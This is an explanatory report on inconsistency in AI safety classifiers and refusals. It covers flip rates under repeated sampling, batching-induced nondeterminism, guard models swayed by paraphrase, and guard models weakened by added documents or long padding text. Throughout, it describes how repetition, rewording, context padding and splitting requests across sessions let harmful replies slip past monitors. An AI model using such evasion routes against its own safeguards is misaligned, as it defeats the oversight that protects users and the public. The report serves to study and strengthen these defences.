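# Variance in AI safety classifiers and refusals, and what it implies for rare severe misses

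## What are safety thresholds, and what does it mean for them to be noisy?

A company that offers a language model to the public normally has a written policy on what the model must not help with, such as building weapons or breaking into other people's computers. The company enforces this policy in two ways. It trains the assistant, the model that answers users, to refuse certain requests. It also runs safety classifiers, or guard models, which are separate models that score a request or a reply for harm. A classifier flags or blocks anything that scores at or above a chosen value, called the threshold. Nobody sets such a number for the assistant's own refusals, but they have a rough threshold too, somewhere between the clearly harmless requests it answers and the clearly harmful ones it refuses.

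Neither threshold is applied quite consistently. A system may refuse a request and later answer the same one, or refuse one phrasing and answer another that asks for the same thing. Enforcement variance is variation in whether a system refuses or flags a request when the policy and the meaning of the request stay the same. For most requests it is a nuisance, but it becomes a safety problem where one wrong decision could do grave harm, because even an unlikely error has many chances to happen when a system handles many millions of requests.

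### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to troubleshoot a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. The question is "dual-use" because either a vaccine researcher or someone planning a weapon might ask it. A classifier reads the request. If it flags the request, the system can block it, send it to a slower and more careful check, or hand it to another model. Otherwise the assistant writes a reply, which may be a refusal if its training leads it to refuse. A second classifier reads the reply before or while the user receives it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call these two jobs prompt classification and response classification; some guard models do both. Checking the reply gives the system another chance to stop a harmful reply when a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around the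 safeguards, has kept the assistant from refusing.

Deployed systems have more parts than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a fast "topical" classifier that scans every conversation for messages related to biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. It sends these to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to determine where a reply falls in a list of threats, which blocks high-risk replies. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the assistant's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the text, runs a separate check, and then blocks the reply or lets it continue.

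Human review happens late, if at all. OpenAI may send accounts that reach certain risk levels to deeper automated review, and in some cases to manual review, after which it can restrict or ban them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also combines automated detection with human review. Account review can stop a user from continuing, but it can't undo a reply the user has already read.

A system can also send a request to a less capable model for a reply, instead of refusing it or answering it as usual. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier fires on a request to the model Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

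Some misses have nothing to do with a threshold. Developers can use OpenAI's moderation service to score both the request and the reply in their own products, but according to OpenAI's documentation, a moderation step can fail and return an error instead of scores. If a developer streams a reply word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole reply has been generated. A product that ignores either problem can show users harmful text that the classifier has not scored.

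A harmful reply gets through a layered system only if every layer fails to stop it. The layers add more protection when they fail on different requests, so OpenAI trains the assistant's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many guard models are language models that answer with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces a word, a language model computes a number for each candidate, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that word more likely. Liu and colleagues turn the logits for the two words into a score between 0 and 1. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s the logit for "safe", then

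score = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

Equal logits give 0.5, and an "unsafe" logit that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88. That number can be read as an 88% chance that harm is present only if the classifier is well calibrated, which a later section examines.

A classifier's score leads to a decision only once someone chooses a threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harm along with a true-or-false flag, and developers can ignore the flag and write their own rule based on the scores. Google's *Safety settings*, its guide for Gemini developers, lists a few options: block content only when the probability of harm is high, when it is medium or above, when it is low or above, or not at all.

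The system can make two kinds of error. A miss is a case that the system let through but should have stopped under the policy. A false alarm is a harmless case that the system refused or flagged. The invented counts below show what one classifier might do with 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, let through (misses) | Harmless, stopped (false alarms) | Harmless, let through |
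|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 9,850 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 400 | 9,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the misses from 20 to 5 and raises the false alarms from 50 to 400. This happens because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some harmful requests look innocent and some harmless ones look alarming, so both can score 0.6. A lower threshold flags everything the higher one flagged, plus any requests that score between the two, so lowering it can never add misses or remove false alarms. Harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones, so a lower threshold can sharply reduce the share of flags that are correct, here from about six in ten to about two in ten.

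Anthropic knowingly accepted more false alarms when it launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every biology query, reasoning that misuse of the model in that field could be catastrophic. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless content that its classifiers block out of caution. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the company explains that widening this margin gives more confidence of catching harmful requests but produces more false alarms. When it brought Fable 5 back into service with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms. That requires a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, which takes new training data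 and retraining.

### The per-request miss probability

Safety tests commonly send each harmful request to a model once and record whether the model refused or complied. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, calls this single-shot testing and points out that it assumes one reply represents what the model would always do. Under that assumption, every request has a fixed label, "refused" or "complied", and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests labeled "complied".

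A miss probability describes a harmful request better than a label does. It is the chance that the system lets that request through on a single try. A request with a miss probability of 5% will be refused in 19 out of 20 single-shot tests on average, and a tester who sees one of those refusals will class it with the requests that the system never answers. Estimating the probability requires repeating the request. Larsen does this with a "compliance rate", the share of replies to a request in which the model complied. Partial answers form a third category, and whether they count as misses depends on what the policy forbids. The compliance rate also covers only the assistant. A full system's miss probability depends on its classifiers too, so a figure means little unless it comes with a list of the layers that were running.

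The average miss rate is the mean of these probabilities over all harmful requests, and very different systems can have the same mean. Suppose one system always blocks the same nine of ten harmful requests and always misses the tenth, while another misses each of the ten one time in ten. Both have an average miss rate of 10%, and testing each request once would find one miss on average in either system. The first system's developers can find and fix its single failure. The second system doesn't reliably stop any of the ten requests, so a user who keeps trying will succeed with any of them.

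The two systems differ in their flip rate, the share of requests that receive at least two different decisions across repeated runs or rewordings. The flip rate is zero in the first system and approaches 100% in the second as the number of runs grows. Flips concentrate on requests with a small margin, which here means the distance between a request's average score and the threshold (Anthropic's "safety margin" is instead a band of content). If the threshold is 0.50 and scores vary by up to 0.05 either way, a request that averages 0.53 can fall on either side of the threshold, while one that averages 0.90 always stays above it. A later section shows mathematically how this variation leads to misses.

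### Where the variation comes from

Some of the noise appears even when a model receives the same text twice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a sampling temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely token, and higher temperatures make other tokens more likely to be chosen. The random seed is the starting number for the generator used to make these choices. The same seed should reproduce the same reply if everything else is equal, while a new seed may produce a different one.

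Larsen notes that an assistant's replies may differ even at temperature zero, where the seed should not matter, and names the arithmetic of graphics processors as a likely cause. These chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. This is usually harmless, but it can decide which token is chosen when two are almost tied. If one token begins an apology and the other begins a set of instructions, the rest of the reply tends to follow from that choice. A classifier that checks the assistant's replies can therefore reach different decisions on the same request, even if it always gives the same score to the same text.

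Wording and context are another source of variance. Users can make the same request bluntly or politely, in English or in Welsh, in an opening message or after an hour of unrelated talk. Running one phrasing a thousand times doesn't measure this variance, because a system may treat each phrasing consistently but still treat different phrasings differently. Context can also change what a request means. Anthropic observes that with many cybersecurity tasks, only the context, such as who is doing the work and with what authorisation, separates legitimate requests from harmful ones. A system that refuses a stranger and helps a verified security tester is applying its policy, as is one that applies the stricter refusal boundary OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. A change of decision counts as enforcement variance only if neither the meaning nor the policy has changed, and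 deciding whether two prompts mean the same thing is a matter of judgment.

The last source of noise is change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and tells developers that they may need to recalibrate rules they have built on its scores. A rule that blocks content at 0.7 may therefore catch different content next year, even if the developer hasn't changed it. A new assistant can also come with new classifiers. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its safeguards. In August 2026 it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to let more harmless requests through, and for the later Fable 5.1 it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Deliberate changes like these may combine a revised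 rule with a revised classifier, and users outside the company can't tell the two apart. Drift is any change over time in a classifier's behaviour or in what its scores mean, whether or not anyone intended it.

The variation described so far is in the system itself, but errors in measuring it can look identical in the data. A grader, often another language model, has to judge whether each reply was harmful. If the assistant gives the same reply twice and the grader marks it "refused" once and "partial" once, the assistant appears to have changed its behavior when it hasn't. Having the grader mark identical text several times reveals this kind of noise, but not mistakes the grader makes every time, which the later section on grading errors covers.

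### What makes a miss severe

A severe miss is one that could cause grave harm, however rarely it occurs. The score that triggers a block often doesn't measure severity. Google states that its Gemini filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching the speaker might get a higher probability than one about a robot slashing the speaker up, though a reader might find the second worse. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity, and notes that content can be low on one and high on the other. A developer with both scores could set a lower probability threshold for more severe content and accept more false alarms there.

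Severity also depends on what the user can do with the reply. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single reply that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That is plausible for a novice, but less so for a trained person who lacks one piece of information and might need only one reply. In cybersecurity, the company prioritises attacks that work repeatedly across tasks, but it also tracks narrow failures that supply an important step towards severe harm. Its cybersecurity scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software and the disruption of critical infrastructure. It also warns that a user can split a harmful project into individually permissible pieces across several sessions and accounts, so that no single reply looks like a severe miss.

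A low average miss rate doesn't determine the number of severe misses. Suppose a system receives 100,000 harmful requests, 100 of which could lead to severe harm, and it misses 100 of the 100,000, or 0.1%. If it misses the severe requests at the same rate as the rest, the expected number of severe misses is 0.1, and most likely there are none. But suppose the severe requests come from skilled people who disguise them well, and the system misses 20 of those 100 and 80 of the other 99,900. The average miss rate is still 0.1%, but there are 20 severe misses.

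## How often does the same request get a different decision?

The simplest test of enforcement variance is to send a model the exact same harmful request many times and count how often its decision changes. Small open models, which anyone can download and test, change their decision on roughly a fifth to a quarter of harmful requests within 20 tries. Given 10,000 tries, some of them answer most harmful requests at least once. Researchers have published far less about the large commercial systems. The best of these refuse plainly harmful requests very consistently in short tests, but short tests can't reveal rare misses.

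### Twenty replies to each request

Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and were used without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

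Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received at least two different labels. A single stray reply out of 20 is enough to count as a flip, so Larsen also calculates a Safety Stability Index (SSI), which is the share of replies that fall into the most common category:

SSI = (number of replies in the most common category) / (total number of replies).

A request with 16 refusals, three partial answers and one full compliance scores 0.8, because 16 of its 20 replies fall in the most common category. Scores range from about 1/3, when the three categories are about equally common, to 1, when all replies fall in the same category. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. Only 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable, so most flips were occasional departures from a clear majority.

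Many flips were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. The average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The 11.4% figure is more relevant to misses because it includes only requests that the model fully answered on some tries and refused or partly answered on others.

The table gives the share of requests with mixed labels, first across all 20 replies and then among the five replies at each temperature.

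| Model | All 20 replies | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

On average, the flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The first column is higher than the others partly because 20 tries give a model more chances to flip than five do. For the same reason, flip rates from studies with different numbers of tries aren't comparable. But the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because the replies became less coherent.

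Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, one reply drawn at random from the 20 matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests. The match rate was 98.7% for replies at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three replies per request for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. The majority label is a lenient standard for severe misses, though, because a request that the model answers once in 20 tries still counts as refused.

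### Which requests flip

Larsen sorted the requests into types of harm by searching for keywords. Copyright requests, such as asking for the text of a protected book, were by far the least stable.

| Type of request | Number | Mean SSI | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

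The models complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing protected text counts as harm. Copyright requests make up about an eighth of the set but most of its least stable requests, so the headline flip rates probably overstate the variance for graver harms. That variance is still a concern, since about one in five hacking requests was also unstable. The self-harm result is based on only 15 requests.

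The wording and length of a request only weakly predicted how stable the decision was. Decisions were slightly more stable for requests with alarming words such as "bomb" or "kill" (a correlation of 0.18 with the index) and slightly less stable for requests of several sentences (−0.21). If those patterns hold more widely, they are unhelpful, because a skilled attacker is more likely to send a long request in neutral language than a short one containing "bomb".

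A study of content moderation supports the idea that unclear rules cause unstable decisions. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had a model judge whether Reddit's written rules could justify a given moderation decision. They ran the model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0.1 on each of 100 contested cases, half of them chosen because earlier checks had given inconsistent results. In 44 cases, the model called the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs. Raising the temperature tenfold made only a modest difference, which suggests that random sampling was not the main cause of the inconsistency.

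A more direct test of the rules' role used 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community. When a model was given only the rules' titles, it labeled the opposite decision as also justifiable in 18.2% of cases. With the full text, including exceptions and worked examples, that fell to 7.4%. The model was reviewing past decisions, so these figures don't measure how often a live filter would change its decision on the same request. But they do suggest that some enforcement variance comes from the policy, and that a company could reduce it by writing clearer rules.

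### Ten thousand tries

Twenty replies are too few to reveal much about a request that a model answers once in a thousand tries. To look for such cases, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, from StrongREJECT, another standard collection. They sampled 10,000 replies to each query from each of five open models at temperature 1.0. A grader model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and they counted those scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they took one reply per query with greedy decoding, the method a model uses at temperature zero.

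| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one greedy try | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In a standard test, Llama 3.1 8B would have answered about five of the 313 queries, but with enough tries it answered about 232. The number of tries also changed the ranking of the models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 tries per query.

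A query counts toward the last column if even one of its 10,000 replies is harmful, so a high percentage doesn't mean that the model often complies. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of tries, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. With so many replies per query, grading errors matter more than usual. If the grader wrongly marked an average of one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, about 63% of queries with only harmless replies would appear to have a harmful one. The totals for Phi-4 and Olmo are well below 63%, so the grader can't have made errors that often on those models, at least not evenly across queries. Rarer errors could still inflate every figure in the column.

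The models differ widely. Olmo 3 gave no harmful reply to about four-fifths of the queries in 10,000 tries each, so even a small model can avoid frequent lapses. Angell and colleagues also measured how rewording a query changes the probability of a harmful reply, and built a way to estimate that probability that needs less computation. Later sections describe both.

A short test can give a distorted picture of how many times a user must repeat a request to get an answer. On average, that number is one divided by the compliance rate. Larsen calculated it for the 454 combinations of request and model, out of 3,504, that produced at least one full compliance within 20 replies, and found a median of two tries. The median excludes the remaining combinations, which may include many that would take hundreds or thousands of tries and some that would never work.

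*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeatedly tests language models under stress, as engineers have long done with devices to find out how often they fail. It tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, with 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero and fewer at higher temperatures. All four models had some failures at temperature zero, and each had a smaller share of prompts with no failures than in a test with three replies per prompt.

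A model's failure rate depended on what counted as a failure. At temperature zero, Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful replies 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about four. If replies that are neither harmful nor clear refusals also count as failures, the rates are 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 11. Counting gibberish as well raises GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 7.8% and lowers the ratio to 2.5.

Broadwater contrasts these rates with the two models' near-identical scores in the three-reply test, 0.978 and 0.989, and concludes that shallow testing hides large differences. Repetition alone can't explain the contrast, because more tries make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. On the scale Broadwater describes for the three-reply test, the labels from the 100-reply test would give Gemma only about 0.88, so the two tests probably used different grading. The drop in failure-free prompts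 is a stronger result, because repetition should produce it if models fail intermittently.

### Why decisions change without random sampling

Larsen found that decisions flipped on 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature zero, largely because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

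A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can't see or control.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured when these small differences change the model's choice of token. They ran a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, on ordinary text, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes came at steps where the logits of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps. Nothing changed when they ran the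 same sequences alone twice, so batching caused the changes.

The size of the disturbance depends on the number format. Models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 or float16, and bfloat16 keeps fewer digits. On one type of graphics chip, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the more precise 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computing. The effect also depended on the length of the text. For a related model in bfloat16, batching disturbed more than half of the steps in 256-token sequences and none in 512-token sequences. A developer who tested only the longer sequences would wrongly conclude that batching had no effect.

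One changed token can change the rest of a reply, so whole replies differ much more often than single tokens do. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests hidden in encoded text, only 12% to 58% of greedy replies were identical from one run to the next, but the refusal label changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Label changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the average results barely moved. A developer who compares only the overall refusal rate between two runs could easily miss these changes.

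Larsen also found that at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Some flips at this temperature, including at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81, came from the grader, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text.

Batching might make refusals especially inconsistent if models tend to be nearly undecided about whether to refuse harmful requests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this by changing the batch size for both safety prompts and ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. In a first study of three small models, the label changed for 0.51% of the safety items and 0.14% of the ordinary ones.

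Further checks did not support the gap. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were errors by the automatic scorer, such as counting a reworded refusal as a new decision. This lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, although that figure depends on one person's reading. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as the others (a ratio of 0.94). The rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. Flips towards refusal outnumbered flips towards compliance by 159 to 81.

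Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected flips. With standard software, 22 labels changed, but none did with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This confirmed that batching causes variance by changing the order of addition, though in these tests it caused much less variance than random sampling did.

### Classifiers and activation monitors

A classifier that produces a score in a single step still depends on the same arithmetic, although it has no long reply in which an early difference can grow. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 ordinary text classifiers on tasks such as sorting film reviews and news stories, then changed only the way the computer ran them. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bfloat16, labels changed only when the top two classes were close, but the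 scores could change a lot, in one case by 56.7 percentage points.

Padding had a larger effect. Servers add blank tokens to shorter texts to make all texts in a batch the same length. Changing the amount of padding altered about 10% of labels overall, but every change occurred in classifiers based on GPT-2, an older design. These classifiers put the blanks before the text and counted them when numbering word positions, so extra blanks shifted every word's position. No labels changed for the two more recent models that Kasa and colleagues tested, Qwen3 and ModernBERT. Guard models built on recent language models may therefore avoid this problem, but this would need to be tested.

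Kasa and colleagues also prove that a two-class classifier's label can change only if the score moves at least as far as its distance from 0.5. If a developer blocks requests at 0.8 instead, a test that tracks only the more likely class won't detect decisions that flip near 0.8. It would record "unsafe" at both 0.79 and 0.81, while the deployed filter would allow the first request and block the second.

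Some safety systems, including OpenAI's, also read the assistant's internal activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes, which are small classifiers that read these activations, on three open models and ran them under different batch sizes and number formats. The changes in settings flipped 0.076% of decisions when the probes read activations at the end of the prompt, and 2.8% when they read them at the 20th token of the reply.

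Nearly all of that increase came from changes in the text. The probe's decision at the 20th token changed in 0.15% of cases when two runs had produced the same tokens, and in 12.9% when the tokens had diverged. Overall accuracy at that position moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because the changes went almost equally in both directions. The probes sorted film reviews and spam, which is easier than spotting disguised requests for help with a weapon. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder cases with smaller margins.

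### Evidence on frontier systems

Most of these results come from open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, many released in 2024 or 2025, and from laboratory setups without the extra classifiers that protect a commercial service. There is no reason to expect the same flip rates from the leading systems of late 2026. Public tests of commercial models repeat each request only a few times.

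*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026, most of them from leading developers. It includes 15 biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, and each model received each request five times at a temperature of 0.7. Four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused all 75 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. Its three other replies are fewer than the five runs of a single request, so at least one request got mixed decisions. The Claude refusals were blocks by a content filter, so those results reflect the whole service and not only the assistant's training.

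Decisions are less consistent when requests are less clear-cut. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol both refused and answered 1.9% of items at least once, compared with 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though differences in wording may explain some of this.

A perfect score on 75 tries is also compatible with a miss rate of almost 5%, since Weidener and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 95.1% to 100% for the refusal rate. They calculate the interval as if the 75 tries were independent, although these are five repetitions of each of 15 requests. If a model answered one of those requests once in every 1,000 tries, as the small models in the 10,000-sample experiment sometimes did, it would almost certainly refuse all five times.

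## How much do wording and context change the decision?

Ordinary differences in wording, language or attached documents can change a decision that almost never changes when the same wording is run repeatedly. For one harmful request, a simple rewording raised the estimated chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful reply from about one in eight million to more than one in four. Wording also affects guard models' decisions, and these models catch far fewer harmful passages as the amount of harmless text around them grows. However, some of the measured variance comes from rewordings that changed the meaning.

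### Rewording a reply

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether guard models give the same verdict on different phrasings of one reply. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hateful speech, then rephrased each answer with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. The same model judged which paraphrases had the same meaning, and the researchers kept only those. They also used two sets of 15 to 18 sentences that people had written and checked by hand, one of ways to decline a question and one of ways to agree with the user.

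Six open guard models scored every version by the probability that the reply was safe, and replies below 0.5 counted as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos measured the spread by comparing each paraphrase's score with the original's. In the hand-written set, Llama Guard 3 8B gave the sentence "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98, but after at least one prompt that sentence scored 0.96 lower than the original refusal.

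They also counted label flips, meaning original replies with at least one paraphrase on the other side of the threshold. The table gives the flip rates before and after the training described below.

| Guard model | Original scored unsafe, before | After | Original scored safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
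| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Before training, most replies that a guard model scored as unsafe had a paraphrase that it would have let through. Even among replies that scored below 0.25, well inside the unsafe range, paraphrasing flipped the verdict for 36% to 75%, depending on the model. It did so for fewer than 1% of replies that scored 0.75 or more.

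Part of this lopsidedness is probably statistical. If a guard model scores most replies as safe, an unsafe score is more likely to be a stray result, and the scores for paraphrases will tend to fall back in the usual range. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% for some models suggest that few replies scored below 0.25. A flip rate also doesn't show which decision was correct, so some of these flips may have removed false alarms.

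### Training a guard model to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to score paraphrases alike, without any new human labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose one target score t and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The choice of target matters a great deal. Using the mean score reduced flips sharply, but largely because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy dropped. The paper's preferred method sets the target based on the shape of the score distribution. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few score as much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

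With this method, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. That average weights low, middling and high scores equally, however many replies each group contains. The table shows that in five of the six models, flips became rarer among replies first scored unsafe but more common among those first scored safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the total number of flips fell only if more than about a tenth of replies scored unsafe, assuming training left this share unchanged.

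Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels, rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points in five models and fell by 0.1 in the sixth. Both ShieldGemma models still labelled fewer than half of the replies correctly, so a guard model can become more consistent and still be inaccurate. Calibration improved in four models and worsened in the two Granite Guardian models.

The gains partly carried over to styles not included in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips fell in all six models for replies with confidently unsafe scores, but for replies with confidently safe scores they fell in three models and rose in the other three.

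### Rewording a request

An assistant's own refusals can depend even more on phrasing. Angell and colleagues, who ran the experiment with 10,000 replies per query in the previous section, also had the model Grok-3 write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 harmful queries. The rewrites were not attempts to get past safeguards. For each of the 7,725 rewrites, they estimated the probability of a harmful reply, using a sampling method explained in a later section.

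The probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. The table shows results for two randomly chosen queries, with the original wording beside the rewrite that had the highest estimated probability.

| Model | Query A, original | Query A, highest rewrite | Query B, original | Query B, highest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
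| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0.14 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The smallest of these estimates are too small to check by ordinary sampling, but the large ones are easy to check. For each of 100 of the queries, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the original and 100 to its riskiest rewrite. With the rewrites, the share of queries that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

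These figures describe the worst of 25 rewrites, and a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. But a widely used service receives many wordings of the same request, and the worst can account for most of its average rate of harmful replies. For query B on Llama 3.1 8B, the average across the original and its 25 rewrites would be about 1% even if only the worst rewrite ever produced a harmful reply. That is more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original alone.

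### Documents and long conversations

Many products search a collection of documents and add what they find to the user's request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how these additions affect five guard models: three versions of Llama Guard and two general models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, instructed to act as guards. Each model judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added.

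The verdict changed for 10.9% of requests on average, and for 24% with Llama Guard 4. She et al. distinguish changes that correct an error from changes that create one. Every request was harmful, so a change from "unsafe" to "safe" always created a miss. On average, 72% of the changes were of this kind, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The balance was the opposite for harmless requests, where about 14% of verdicts changed. Only a third of those changes created a false alarm, and the rest removed one. Adding the passages therefore had much the same effect as making the threshold more lenient.

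That explanation fits the checks on replies less well. Adding documents to the user's message, while keeping the reply the same, changed the verdict on replies to harmful requests in 8.4% of cases. She and colleagues labelled 200 flips by hand, 50 of them from harmless requests, and found that 127 turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. They stress the danger of missed harm, but only 107 of the 200 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". The other 93 went from "safe" to "unsafe", so at least 20 of the 127 new errors were false alarms.

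One document was enough to cause most of the flips, and using ten usually added few more. Random passages also caused flips, so the documents didn't have to be relevant to the request. Two simple remedies did little. More reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guard models to ignore the documents reduced flips for three of the five when they checked requests, but for four of them it increased the share of flips that created errors.

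Making the text much longer has a larger effect. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful and harmless passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful passages that the guard models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless passages they correctly allowed fell by only 1.3 points. Llama Guard 4's catch rate fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell from 83.7% to 68.9%.

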